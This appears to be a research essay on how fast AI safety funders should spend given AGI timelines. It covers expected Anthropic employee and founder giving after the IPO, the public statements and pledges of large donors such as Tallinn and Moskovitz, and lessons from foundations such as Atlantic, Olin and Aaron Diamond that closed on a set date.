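| Nan Ransohoff of Stripe, May 2026 | Intended giving from leading US AI firms | At least $37 billion a year |
| TechCrunch, November 2026 | Anthropic's fund, staff pledges and company match, at $95 a share | $156 billion |
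| The same, at the $83 offer price | As above | $136 billion |
| The same, at the November 23 close of $87.64 | As above | $144 billion |

Ransohoff's figure comes from the KSL report, and the last three come from Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*. They exclude the personal pledges of Anthropic's seven co-founders, worth another $112 billion at the offer price.

About half of the $144 billion belongs to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company that Anthropic owns and has given 5 percent of its own shares. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* quotes Anthropic's examples of how the fund might spend: large gifts to traditional nonprofits, or direct payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic has not announced when the fund will start paying out, and AI safety organisations would be unwise to count on much of it.

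The other half comes from employees and is more relevant. Anthropic matches the shares they pledge to charity three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff, so a longer-serving employee who pledges $1 million directs $4 million to charity. About half of the staff take part. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged $23 billion, which would bring $53 billion in matching shares. That is an average match of 2.3 to one, so about two-thirds of the pledged value must come from people who get the higher rate.

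At the November 23 price, the pledges and the match come to about $70 billion. KSL reports that Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014. How much reaches AI safety in a year depends on two guesses, the share that donors choose to give to the field and the number of years over which they spend it:

| Share for AI safety | Spent over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
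|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.4 billion a year | $0.7 billion | $0.35 billion |
| 25% | $3.5 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 50% | $7.0 billion | $3.5 billion | $1.8 billion |

Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI in 2026. In most of these cases, Anthropic's employees would give at least that much, but in the slowest case they would give only about a third as much.

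### When the shares can become grants

Anthropic employees had one chance to sell shares before the IPO. In February 2026, the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Dina's *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (2026) reports that staff could sell 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading in November. Most of the rest falls under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after the IPO. The lock-up lasts 180 days for most holders and 365 for the co-founders and the largest shareholders, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

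The 180 days end in mid-May 2027, or sooner if the company reports its first-quarter results before then. Until the period ends, many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares. So as of December 2026, the company has gone public but most of the expected giving has yet to happen.

Even after May, the money may not reach working charities for some time. Employees can put their shares into donor-advised funds, which have no minimum payout. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, one of the fund providers that work with Anthropic, expects AI workers to give sooner than earlier generations of donors. He may be right, but he has a business interest in saying so. Someone with a demanding job and a new fortune, who has usually already received the tax deduction, can easily put off choosing grants for a year or two.

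If employees gave slowly while Coefficient Giving gave quickly, the result would look a lot like Trammell's handover. Coefficient Giving would spend quickly because it expected these new donors to take over, while they would feel no rush because the field already looked well funded. If neither side knew the other's plans, grantees could face a gap between the two sources of funding.

### Fast spending with long timelines

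The AGI forecast matters little to the decision to give now when other donors' giving is about to jump. With logarithmic returns to giving, a 5 percent investment return and a 1 percent discount rate for other risks, a small donor who expects no AGI should give now if total giving will grow by more than about 4 percent next year. A small donor whose median forecast for AGI is five years away should give now unless total giving will shrink by more than about 10 percent, so both should give now if total giving is about to double.

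Money expected from other donors can greatly change how fast a fund should spend. For example, under the basic rule, a $4 billion fund with a median AGI forecast of about 17 years would spend 5 percent, or $200 million, a year. But if other donors give $1 billion a year now and will give $4 billion a year from the third year on, the fund does best to spend everything in the first two years, at about $2.1 billion a year. Total giving in those two years would then be $3.1 billion a year, still less than the $4 billion a year that follows.

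Someone who knew only the fund's spending rate and worked backwards from it using the basic rule would conclude that the fund expected AGI in about 16 months.

In practice the field couldn't absorb that much so quickly, and a very patient funder might prefer to wait until the new donors had finished. That wait could be long, because if total giving stays at four times today's level, a funder who expects no AGI would need about 35 years of investment growth to make up for the lower value of each dollar.

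Coefficient Giving's recent growth could be misread in the same way, because its GiveWell announcement ranked expected money ahead of AI timelines. How its spending changes across causes would be a better clue to its timelines. If it is responding mainly to expected money, it should speed up spending most where Anthropic's donors are likely to give, and slow down once they start. If short timelines are the main reason, it should also speed up AI work that no new donor is likely to support, and keep going after the new money arrives.

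### If the money does not arrive

Every $10 fall in Anthropic's share price from its November 23 level removes about $16 billion from the $144 billion estimate. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 two trading days after their debut. *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a CBS News report republished by Ya Libnan, cites a study by the financial firm Truist of 32 very large IPOs, in which more than half of the shares fell by at least 50 percent at some point in their first year. The field already lost one fortune that existed mostly on paper when FTX collapsed.

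A small donor can have good reason to give early despite this risk. Suppose that in Kaufman's example there is some chance that the new money never comes and other donors give $1 million again next year. With logarithmic returns and no investment growth, giving all $200,000 now is still best unless that chance is above 81 percent. If the new money never comes, other donors give the same amount in both years, so the small donor loses little by giving everything this year.

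If existing funding falls at the same time, so that other donors give only $500,000 next year, the threshold drops to 39 percent, and above it the donor should hold some money back. This could happen in AI safety. Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic, and KSL cites a New York Times report that they moved their stake into a nonprofit last year. A slump in AI shares could therefore hurt both the field's largest funder and its expected new donors at once.

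The calculation also leaves out the damage to organisations that have to lay off new hires. A funder who gives early because it expects Anthropic money later can limit that damage by funding salaries two or three years ahead, or by favouring work that stays useful if no more money comes, such as training and finished research.

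## What large individual donors say about timelines and when they will give

Much of the money that might reach AI safety groups before AGI belongs to a handful of very rich people. Several have said how soon they expect very powerful AI, and most have promised to give away a large part of their wealth, but almost none has used a timeline forecast to decide when to give.

### Moskovitz and Tuna

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, publicly promising to give away at least half of their wealth during their lifetimes or in their wills. They later made a stricter commitment to give away nearly everything within their lifetimes, and they have given more than $5 billion so far. Coacci's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* puts Moskovitz's fortune at $10 billion, besides another $10 billion that the couple has placed in Good Ventures, and describes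 their goal as giving as much as they can as quickly as they can.

Neither Cari Tuna nor Dustin Moskovitz names a year for AGI in their founders' letter or in Tuna's 2026 interview with Stanford PACS. Tuna does describe how AI came to feel urgent to her. For most of her time as a donor, she cared most about global health, which received the couple's largest grants, including at least $300 million to the Malaria Consortium. She was glad that colleagues worked on AI safety but did not fully share their urgency. When the couple began funding the field in 2015, "the timeline to any of it mattering seemed distant". She changed her mind because she watched AI progress speed up year after year and trusted the colleagues closest to it, not because of any single argument.

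Tuna added that she had changed her mind most about the importance of letting the people who understand a subject best set the direction, even when she finds that direction less intuitive. So the pace of the couple's AI giving probably depends more on the timelines of Coefficient Giving's staff than on any date Tuna has in mind.

She also wants to move faster for a reason unrelated to AI. Open Philanthropy identified lead poisoning as a possible cause in 2019 but held back, partly to wait for more research, and she regrets the lost years. When the interviewer asked what success would look like in five to ten years, she said she hoped their giving would have helped the world navigate transformative AI. This suggests she thinks transformative AI could arrive by then, but the interviewer chose the period, so her answer is weak evidence of a forecast.

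### Tallinn's pledge in ether

Jaan Tallinn is unusually open about his giving and keeps a public page with his policies and results. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), he committed to funding grants each year from 2020 to 2024 worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network.

| Year | Lowest price of ether | Commitment | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
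| 2021 | $718 | $14.4 million | $22 million |
| 2024 | $2,100 | $42 million | $51 million |

The 2021 figures come from *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022) and those for 2024 from *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025). The dollar value of Tallinn's commitment nearly tripled because the price of ether did. Someone who saw only the grants might have concluded that his timelines had shortened.

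Using the year's lowest price protects the donor, because the commitment can fall but not rise during the year. A donor who sells ether to pay for it never has to sell more than 20,000 coins, and about 13,300 are enough if the average sale price is 50 percent above the low.

The effect on the spending rate depends on what else the donor owns. Suppose a donor holds 200,000 ether, worth $400 million at $2,000 each, and promises either 20,000 ether or $40 million in grants for the year. The table shows the share of the donor's wealth that the grants take if ether's price changes before the donor gives.

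| Price of ether | Pledge in dollars | Pledge in ether | Pledge in ether, with $400 million in other assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20% | 10% | 3.3% |
| $2,000 | 10% | 10% | 5.0% |
| $6,000 | 3.3% | 10% | 7.5% |

If a donor owns only ether, a pledge in ether keeps the rate steady, but grantees' income rises and falls with the market. A pledge in dollars keeps their income steady, but the donor has to sell a fifth of the fund after a crash. In the last column, the rate changes with the price of ether, which has no obvious connection to AGI, and it drops to 0.9 percent if the other assets grow tenfold while ether stays at $2,000.

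Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, and Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) credits the company with making him a billionaire. In September 2026, the Estonian broadcaster ERR, relaying a Wall Street Journal profile, put his fortune at $12 billion and his total support for AI safety at about $170 million. ERR's article, *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, takes the second figure from his own list of donations. His $42 million commitment for 2024 equals 0.35 percent of $12 billion.

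Tallinn did not announce a new multi-year formula when the pledge ended. He promised at least $10 million for the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expected to recommend between $10 million and $20 million. The Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* puts the round's final total at $34.3 million. A dozen evaluators estimate how the value of each additional dollar to an applicant declines, and Tallinn decides how much to defer to each evaluator. The total can therefore respond to the quality of the applications, much as it would with a grant bar. Nearly $10 million of the $34.3 million consists of matching pledges, which pay out only if the grantees raise money elsewhere. The round doesn't cover all of Tallinn's giving for the year, so its total is not comparable with the $51 million.

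### What Tallinn says about timing

In late April 2026, Tallinn said on physicist Steve Hsu's podcast that his AI timelines were highly uncertain but "probably years, not decades". He said he mostly defers to the researchers behind the *AI 2027* scenario, whose work he has funded. The 2025 round recommended another $2 million for them. He avoids giving his overall probability of catastrophe because he fears it could become self-fulfilling, but he guessed that humanity would be about 80 percent doomed if he stopped working on AI risk.

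He has been alarmed about AI since at least 2011, when, ERR reports, he put his chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in double digits on a call with Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei. That estimate had no year attached, so it is weak evidence of how fast he thought he should give.

A reader of Tallinn's 2024 overview asked him whether he had an endgame for his giving in light of his timelines. He answered that he had "no plan". He wrote that his timelines were quite uncertain and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wasn't obvious what to spend it on.

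With a five-year median, the basic rule would have Tallinn spend 14.9 percent of $12 billion, or $1.8 billion, in the first year. He told Hsu that the whole world probably spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety, so he would have to spend nearly twice as much as the entire field. His low spending rate therefore doesn't prove that he doubts his timeline, but the field's small size doesn't justify spending only $50 million a year either. He could pay for more grantmakers and new organisations, and some of his current priorities need no new researchers. He said he is shifting from talking to legislators towards building public demand for rules on AI, and campaigns can usually absorb money faster than laboratories.

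### The Anthropic founders

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that all seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. He gave no date for the donations. Fortune (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that each co-founder is worth about $3.7 billion, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion in total.

The pledge appeared in Dario Amodei's essay on the risks of advanced AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei wrote that "powerful AI" could be only one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer. But he justified the pledge by the danger of extreme inequality, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He also criticised rich people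 in technology who dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless, calling their attitude "cynical and nihilistic" (NDTV, *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*).

In August 2023, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that something much like AGI could be two to three years away, and in 2025 he was still talking about two to three years. Google considered AGI plausible by 2030, and Fortune (2025) described the timelines of people at other leading AI companies as slightly shorter.

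The founders' pledge to give 80 percent has no date, so they could give nothing for 30 years and still keep it. The only fixed date is November 2027, 22 months after the essay, when the lock-up on their shares ends. On the shortest timeline Amodei mentioned, powerful AI would arrive before they can freely sell.

Giving to reduce inequality also suggests a different schedule from giving to prevent catastrophe. If AI concentrates wealth, money to counter that may be at least as useful after AGI as before. A founder whose main concern is inequality could therefore expect AGI next year and still see no reason to hurry.

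### Buterin and donors with other motives

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made one of the largest gifts in the field. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written site and a weak source, values his 2021 gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute at $665.8 million. It estimates his current wealth at $500 million to $1 billion and his current AI safety giving at $15 million or more a year.

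Vitalik Buterin's recorded statements concern how fast AI should develop. According to Coinlive, he said in a public debate that an eight-year timeline to AGI would be safer than a four-year one. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Warns of the Catastrophic Potential of Superintelligent AI* (2025) reports his warning in August 2025 that humanity is not good enough at aligning its values to ensure that superintelligent AI benefits everyone. Neither statement gives a date for AGI or a horizon for his own giving. His 2021 gift was large and fast, but without a forecast from that time, it can't count as a response to short timelines.

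Jeff Atwood, co-founder of the programmers' site Stack Overflow, has the clearest deadline of these donors, though he isn't focused on AI. In January 2025 he promised to give away half of his family's wealth within five years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A New Giving Pledge?* (2025) says that he took MacKenzie Scott as his model and wants to keep the American Dream open to all Americans. If he spreads the money evenly, he will give a fifth of the pledged sum each year. Someone who applied the basic rule in reverse to that rate would infer a median AGI forecast of less than four years.

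At the other extreme, some donors have set no public deadline for their giving except their own death. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Reid Hoffman, an AI investor with a $1 billion foundation, among the signers of the Giving Pledge. The pledge does not require either man to give anything before AGI. Altman has put $14 million into a study of unconditional cash payments, which he helped start because he was concerned about AI's effect on ordinary people's incomes.

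### Do short timelines go with short horizons?

| Donor | Stated timeline | Stated horizon | Amounts | Does the donor link them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | No year given | Their lifetimes | Over $5 billion given | Tuna links AI progress to urgency, but sets no date |
| Tallinn | "Probably years, not decades" | Yearly pledge to 2024, then none | $51 million in 2024, about $170 million to AI safety overall | No. He says he has no plan |
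| Anthropic founders | Amodei: possibly one to two years from January 2026 | None | 80% of their wealth pledged | No. Amodei cites inequality |
| Buterin | No forecast, but prefers eight years to four | None | $665.8 million in one gift in 2021 | No |
| Atwood | None | Five years, for half his wealth | Tens of millions of dollars pledged | No |

The table shows no sign that donors with shorter timelines set earlier deadlines. Tallinn and Amodei have the two shortest timelines but have set no closing date, and the one donor with a five-year deadline gave no forecast. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the table includes only people who chose to speak publicly, so it would miss a donor with short timelines who gives quickly and quietly.

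Deadlines are also a poor measure of how fast donors give. Moskovitz and Tuna have promised only to finish giving in their lifetimes, but their known commitments for 2026 come to roughly 9 percent of their estimated wealth. Tallinn's recent giving is well under 1 percent of his. Some of this difference has little to do with AGI.

### Why a donor with short timelines might still give slowly

Most of the new fortunes are in shares that their owners could not easily sell until recently. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) describes the field's next wave of money as dependent on two stock market listings. Hsu asked an AI system to estimate Tallinn's stake in Anthropic, and it gave a figure of about $10 billion, which Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected. If that is right, he has about $2 billion in other assets, and $51 million is about 2.6 percent of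 that. This rate is still far below what a ten-year median would imply, but it is six times the rate on his whole fortune.

Illiquid shares delay grants more than commitments, because a donor can give up ownership years before anyone can spend the money. Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle before the company went public, according to Coacci. Slow giving will be harder to attribute to illiquidity once the lock-ups end in 2027.

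Tax rules can also give donors a reason to wait. US donors can deduct gifts of appreciated shares to public charities only up to 30 percent of their income each year, and can carry the excess forward for five years. A founder who earns $50 million a year and gives away $1 billion in shares could deduct at most $90 million over six years. The founder still avoids tax on the shares' increase in value, but could deduct much more by giving in a year when they also sell a lot of stock. US tax rules may matter less to Tallinn, who is Estonian.

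Shares can carry influence as well as money, so short timelines may slow giving. A founder who thinks the next two years will decide how AI turns out, and who trusts their own judgement more than other shareholders', has a reason to keep their votes for those two years. This reasoning fits the Anthropic founders better than Tallinn. Tallinn turned down a board seat because it would have been a conflict of interest, and told Hsu that individual shareholders have less and less say as Anthropic grows. ERR reports that he invested partly because a less safety-minded investor might have taken his place. That was a reason to buy in an early private round, but a much weaker reason to hold shares that anyone can now buy on the stock market.

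Some of these fortunes have grown faster than their owners could reasonably give them away. The value of the Anthropic founders' pledge rose from about $21 billion in January to $112 billion at the November offer price. To keep their wealth at its January level, the founders would have had to give away more than four-fifths of it within ten months. Comparing Tallinn's 2024 giving with his later fortune may understate the share he gave, because he may have had less money in 2024. If he was worth $1 billion then, the $51 million he gave was about 5 percent of his wealth.

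Growth in a donor's wealth can explain why their giving lags behind, but not why they continue to give a small share of it. Under the basic rule with logarithmic returns, a donor whose wealth grows twelvefold should give twelve times as much. If they keep giving the same amount, they have cut their spending rate by more than 90 percent, whatever they say about timelines.

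## Foundations outside AI that set a closing date

Few AI safety donors have named a year by which they will finish giving. Some donors in other fields have, and several large foundations among them have closed on schedule.

### Why donors set an end date

Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, Roebuck, argued that a foundation should spend all its assets within a generation of its donor's death. He required his own fund to do so within 25 years of his death.

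John M. Olin, an American industrialist, borrowed the idea because he feared that later trustees would abandon his views. Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Insider's Guide to Spend Down*, written by James Piereson, the executive director of Olin's foundation, traces that fear to 1977, just after Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board. Ford was frustrated that the foundation showed so little interest in private enterprise in its programmes. Olin thought that if this could happen with a Ford on the board, it could certainly happen to his own foundation.

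Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune in duty-free shops and founded Atlantic Philanthropies, cared more about timing. He believed social problems become more entrenched and more expensive the longer donors leave them. *Operating for Limited Life* (Lurie, 2020), Atlantic's own account of its closing, also quotes his more personal reason for giving early, that "it's a lot more fun than when you're dead."

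These motives call for different rates of spending. A donor who fears disloyal trustees only has to finish giving while people he trusts are in charge, but one who thinks a problem is getting worse should give more in the early years.

### Four foundations that closed

Rosenwald endowed his fund in 1917 with 227,784 Sears shares, and it closed on 30 June 1948. It spent about $22.5 million, more than $10 million of it on the education of Black Americans, according to JTA's *Julius Rosenwald Fund Ends June 30*, a news agency report from April 1948. The fund's best-known programme helped Black communities in the South build schools. BlackPast's *Rosenwald Fund Schools (1912-1932)* counts over 5,300 schools, homes and workshops, which served a third of the region's Black pupils by 1932. Rosenwald died that year, which set the fund's deadline at 1957, so it closed nine years early.

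Aaron Diamond, a New York property developer, decided with his wife Irene in 1984 that their foundation should spend its money within ten years of starting work. He died a few weeks later. *The Aaron Diamond Foundation* (Nash, 2006), a Duke University teaching case, reports that board members told a new adviser, Vincent McGee, about the ten-year limit and added, "of course we're not going to pay attention to that". Irene Diamond spent nearly $20 million of her own money on legal fees and settlements to remove the people who had tried to take over the foundation. In 1986, a new board set 31 December 1996 as the closing date.

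The Diamonds chose the deadline before they made AIDS a priority. Irene Diamond was first interested in heart disease and cancer, until an adviser pointed out that those fields had many funders and AIDS research had few. In October 1987 the city's health commissioner asked her to bring together 10 to 15 foundations to pay for an AIDS laboratory. In the car afterwards, she told McGee that doing this would take forever.

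In 1989 the foundation provided $11 million for an independent research centre, which it opened two years later with the city and New York University. It gave away $220 million in all, including more than $51 million for AIDS, according to Vanity Fair (2000). The deadline gave the foundation a good reason not to spend years assembling partners, although it wasn't set because of the epidemic.

When Olin died in 1982, he left about $50 million to his foundation and a similar sum to support his wife, with the remainder going to the foundation after her death. Piereson writes that the trustees could not plan to close while she was alive. They still spent heavily, and assets fell from $105 million in 1986 to $40 million in 1993. Mrs Olin died late that year, and the foundation received another $100 million. The board then planned to close between 2004 and 2009, and moved towards the earlier date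 after its president died in 2000. The foundation closed in 2005, having spent mainly on free-market scholarship and conservative think tanks.

Atlantic was much larger, with an endowment of nearly $4 billion in 2002. That year, its board resolved to commit all the money by 2016 and close by 2020. It planned to build up the budget for two or three years, hold it at about $400 million for ten, and then taper off. According to Atlantic Philanthropies (2015), as the end approached, the board replaced the taper with a "crescendo of major grants" but kept the same end date. ThinkAdvisor (2012) reported that in July 2012 Atlantic still had $2.2 billion and had yet to grant $1.3 billion of it. Atlantic made its last grants on time, having granted more than $8 billion in total, and closed in September 2020.

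The table compares what three of the foundations gave in one year with the equal yearly payments that would have emptied each fund by its closing date, assuming a 5 percent return. The Atlantic figures come from The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Annual Reports*, and the others from Nash and Piereson.

| Foundation and year | Assets beforehand | Grants | Share of assets | Equal-payment share |
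|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron Diamond, 1987 | $132 million | $8.9 million | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| Aaron Diamond, 1988 | $124 million | $18.6 million | 15.0% | 14.1% |
| Atlantic, 2005 | $4.2 billion | $287 million | 6.8% | 11.3% |
| Olin, 2002 (planned) | $80 million | $20 million | 25% | 28.2% |

Aaron Diamond and Atlantic both started slowly, but Aaron Diamond caught up within two years and Atlantic stayed behind for much longer. Atlantic had no deadline before 2002, yet in some of those years it gave away 10 percent or more of its endowment, so setting a date did not at first make it spend faster.

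### The Gates Foundation's 2045 deadline

In May 2025, Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would spend $200 billion and close at the end of 2045, instead of closing 20 years after his death as previously planned. Miolene (2025), in *Bill Gates commits most of his fortune to Gates Foundation, closing 2045*, quotes his reason: "There are too many urgent problems to solve". He also expects later donors to deal with later problems. *Gates Foundation to spend $200 bn through 2045* (B360, 2025) reports the foundation as saying that AI was increasing what its money could do just as governments were cutting aid. The foundation was treating AI as a reason its grants would achieve more, not as an event that would make later grants useless.

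Under the old rule, the foundation would have closed in about 2060 if Gates lived to 85. If a fixed sum earns 5 percent a year, spending it over 20 years instead of 35 raises the yearly payout by about a third. But the foundation's budget rose only slightly, from $8.74 billion in 2025 (Fortune, 2026) to $9 billion in 2026. The Gates Foundation (2026) describes the new figure as the end of a four-year plan, so the budget was already moving toward that level well before Gates announced the closing date.

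A budget of $9 billion a year from 2026 to 2045 comes to $180 billion, so the foundation will have to spend more than $9 billion in at least one year to reach $200 billion, even if 2025 counts towards the total. The present endowment won't cover the plan, but Gates is to add nearly all of his remaining fortune over time.

### The last years

A closing foundation usually changes its investments first. As it spends, its assets shrink and its promised payments grow, so a fall in the stock market could leave it unable to pay what it has promised. Olin moved from shares to a mix of shares and bonds, then entirely to bonds about four years before closing. Atlantic accepted lower returns in exchange for steadier ones.

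Next, the foundation has to decide which programmes to end. Olin planned to drop organisations that relied on it for less than 5 percent of their budgets, since they could probably manage without it, and to keep funding those that needed it more. Atlantic left these decisions late. Its final grantmaking plan dates from 2012, ten years after it decided to close, and according to its own review, it had sometimes behaved like a perpetual foundation until 2011. "I feel like our runway was just a little too short," Christopher Oechsli, its last president, told Lurie.

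The harm from the delay was clearest in a Californian scheme to prepare school pupils for jobs in health care. Atlantic made the grants to groups that had never worked together, a few months before the programme officer in charge left, and paid out most of the five-year money within 18 months. The scheme ran into trouble from the start, and the few remaining staff had to rescue it. A second risky project, which raised capital for clinics in poor areas, did much better after Atlantic paid to keep on the consultants who had helped design it. Other investors eventually put in three times as much as Atlantic had.

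Piereson warned foundations with money left over near their closing date against "windfall" gifts, made simply to get rid of the cash. Atlantic tried to prevent such gifts by abolishing fixed programme budgets, so staff had no allocation to use up and had to justify each grant separately.

Neither Olin nor Atlantic endowed its best grantees before closing. At a 5 percent payout, replacing a grant of $1 million a year requires an endowment of $20 million. Olin instead planned large final gifts to a handful of organisations, enough to sustain them for three to five years while they looked for other donors. Atlantic paid for buildings, set up new organisations under former staff, and spent its largest grant programme ever on fellowships for people working on health and inequality.

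Atlantic also asked grantees to raise matching money for their final grants. Strong fundraisers did this easily, but smaller groups often found only one-off donations. Many foundations support an organisation for only a few years, so those that gave these groups matching money early might have stopped giving by the time the groups needed them. Atlantic relaxed the requirement for some groups and waived it for a few.

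A foundation also loses staff as its closing date approaches. Atlantic went from 124 people in 2010 to the equivalent of 21.5 full-time staff in March 2018. It gave each employee a projected leaving date with at least six months' notice, increased severance pay with length of service, and grouped departures into two rounds a year. It also paid most or all of the salary for some former staff to spend up to a year at other organisations in the same fields. Although managers knew the closing date, they could rarely predict staffing needs more than two years ahead. They cut the grant management team too quickly and had to add someone back.

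A foundation's work sometimes continues after its office closes. National Review (2005) predicted that Olin would keep writing a few cheques until 2007 or 2008. The Julius Rosenwald Fund (1948) transferred cash to a foundation run by Rosenwald's son, to keep one of its experts working on race relations.

How the grantees fared depended largely on who else could fund them. In 1996, the year the foundation closed, the Diamond research centre left New York University and joined Rockefeller University. *Statement about The Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center Affiliation* lists 74 staff and students and plans for about 120. The Gates Foundation's *The Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center* (2006) records that the centre received $23 million for vaccine research that year, more than twice its founding grant. Irene Diamond and McGee also kept giving after the foundation closed, in New York and elsewhere,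 through a second fund that had to spend its assets within ten years of her death.

Some of Atlantic's grantees outside the United States had relied on it for most of their income and had few other possible funders. Its chief operating officer said that shrinking a nonprofit is much harder than growing one. In Ireland, Atlantic encouraged small groups with similar aims to merge, but few would do more than collaborate. Other grantees kept hoping for another grant after Atlantic had told them there would be none.

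### How much the record proves

These foundations achieved a good deal, but it is hard to show that their closing dates helped. The broadest evidence suggests that the dates made little difference. Francie Ostrower's survey of 850 foundations found that those with limited lives were hard to tell apart from the rest (described in Nonprofit Quarterly, 2016). That fits Atlantic's first nine years after it decided to close, though a survey that includes many foundations with distant deadlines could miss a change that comes only near the end.

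The effect of a closing date can't be tested fairly, because there is no set of foundations with similar sizes, fields and donors that differ only in whether they plan to close. Few large foundations have closed, and their donors chose to close them. Feeney was already making big grants quickly before he set a date, so his boldness may explain both the grants and the deadline.

The deadline's role in the Diamonds' support for AIDS research is easy to overstate. In 1985–86, a directory listed only one foundation in the New York area with a declared emphasis on AIDS, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which has no closing date, so a perpetual foundation could also act early. The Diamonds' more distinctive choice was to fund basic research, for which the health commissioner had spent almost a year looking for a lead donor. The other potential donors had no deadline and had not agreed, but there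 is no evidence that a deadline would have persuaded them.

Much of the history also comes from people with a stake in it. Piereson ran Olin, Nash relied heavily on interviews with McGee, and Atlantic published Lurie's account. Atlantic also commissioned seven reports on its closing from the consultant Tony Proscio, starting in 2010, six years before its last grants. These accounts are franker than one might expect. Philanthropy New York's *Atlantic Philanthropies Shares Four New Reports* mentions two policy initiatives that ran into "shifting currents", and Lurie describes the Californian scheme in some detail but doesn't name the groups involved. The accounts are good evidence about how to close an office or plan a final grant, but weaker evidence about what the grants achieved.

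### Chosen dates, lifetimes and outside events

Aaron Diamond, Atlantic and now Gates each chose a calendar date for closing, while Rosenwald, Olin and the old Gates rule tied closing to someone's lifespan. None of these foundations faced an outside event like AGI, which might make money useless on a date nobody knows.

A foundation that chooses a closing date can plan backwards from it, but people can also ignore or change the date, as the Diamonds' executors meant to and as Gates did. A board can't vote to postpone a death, but rules based on a lifetime usually allow a known amount of time afterwards. Rosenwald's fund had 25 years after he died, and the Gates Foundation would have had 20. AGI might leave no time afterwards in which grants are still useful, so a funder can't wait until it arrives to make a final plan.

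Atlantic's main regret was that it began planning its final grants too late, even though it knew its closing date. The risk of planning too late is therefore greater for a funder whose closing date depends on when AGI arrives. Such a funder can't tell when its last four years have begun, so it should always have an up-to-date list of the grants it would make in those years.

Olin's trustees didn't know when the foundation would inherit Mrs Olin's share, so they spent much of what they had and made a new plan when the money came. AI safety funders waiting for other donors to turn their stock into grants are in a similar position, except that the Olin money was legally certain to go to the foundation.

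Olin's plan to save money for large final gifts does not suit AI safety funders. If Olin earned 5 percent and kept to its planned $20 million a year, it would still have had about $47 million for those gifts at the end of 2003, more than half of what it held in late 2001, and it could be sure that they would still be useful. A funder whose median forecast puts AGI ten years away, and who holds money back for four years, faces a 24 percent chance that AGI arrives in that time. With a five-year median, the chance is 43 percent. Moving everything into bonds is also hard to copy, because an AI safety funder does not know when its payments will end.

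Exit grants matter if the AGI forecast is wrong, so even a funder who thinks money will be worthless after AGI has a reason to make them. A funder who spends everything by 2031 and then sees no AGI will leave its grantees where Atlantic left the small Irish groups, with larger payrolls and no other donor to cover them. Helping grantees find other donors before the money runs out is an inexpensive precaution.

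Staff are harder to reassure without a fixed date. Atlantic gave some employees provisional leaving dates that it could extend, expecting them to be pleased, but several would have preferred a fixed date. A funder preparing for AGI cannot honestly offer one, but it can promise a minimum notice period and severance pay, and set aside the money for both.

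## How a funder's forecast can return to it as grantee urgency

A foundation that closes 25 years after its founder's death does not pay the people who estimate when the founder will die. AI safety funders do pay many of the people who estimate when AGI will arrive. Critics suspect that this creates a loop:

1. The funder adopts a short timeline and perhaps publishes it.
2. It gives money mostly to people who share that timeline or whose plans depend on it.
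3. These grantees produce forecasts, measurements and appeals for more money.
4. The funder reads their output as outside evidence and shortens its timeline again.

Each step is plausible by itself, but the loop works only if all four happen.

### How each step could happen without bad faith

Open Philanthropy has published its thinking about AI since 2015, and *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* collects much of it. Publishing lets outsiders check the reasoning, but few people have time, and many adopt the forecast of someone they respect. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey of 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites where people in the field debate. Respondents most often said that they relied on their own judgement or on Ajeya Cotra's, and each of those answers was at least twice as common as any other.

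Clarke also grouped Cotra, Holden Karnofsky, the researcher Paul Christiano and the biological anchors report into an "Open Philanthropy cluster", because their views rest on similar arguments. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical, and some who said they relied on their own judgement may have absorbed more from others than they realised. Cotra's median was 2040 at the time, so people who relied on her did not necessarily expect AGI within a few years.

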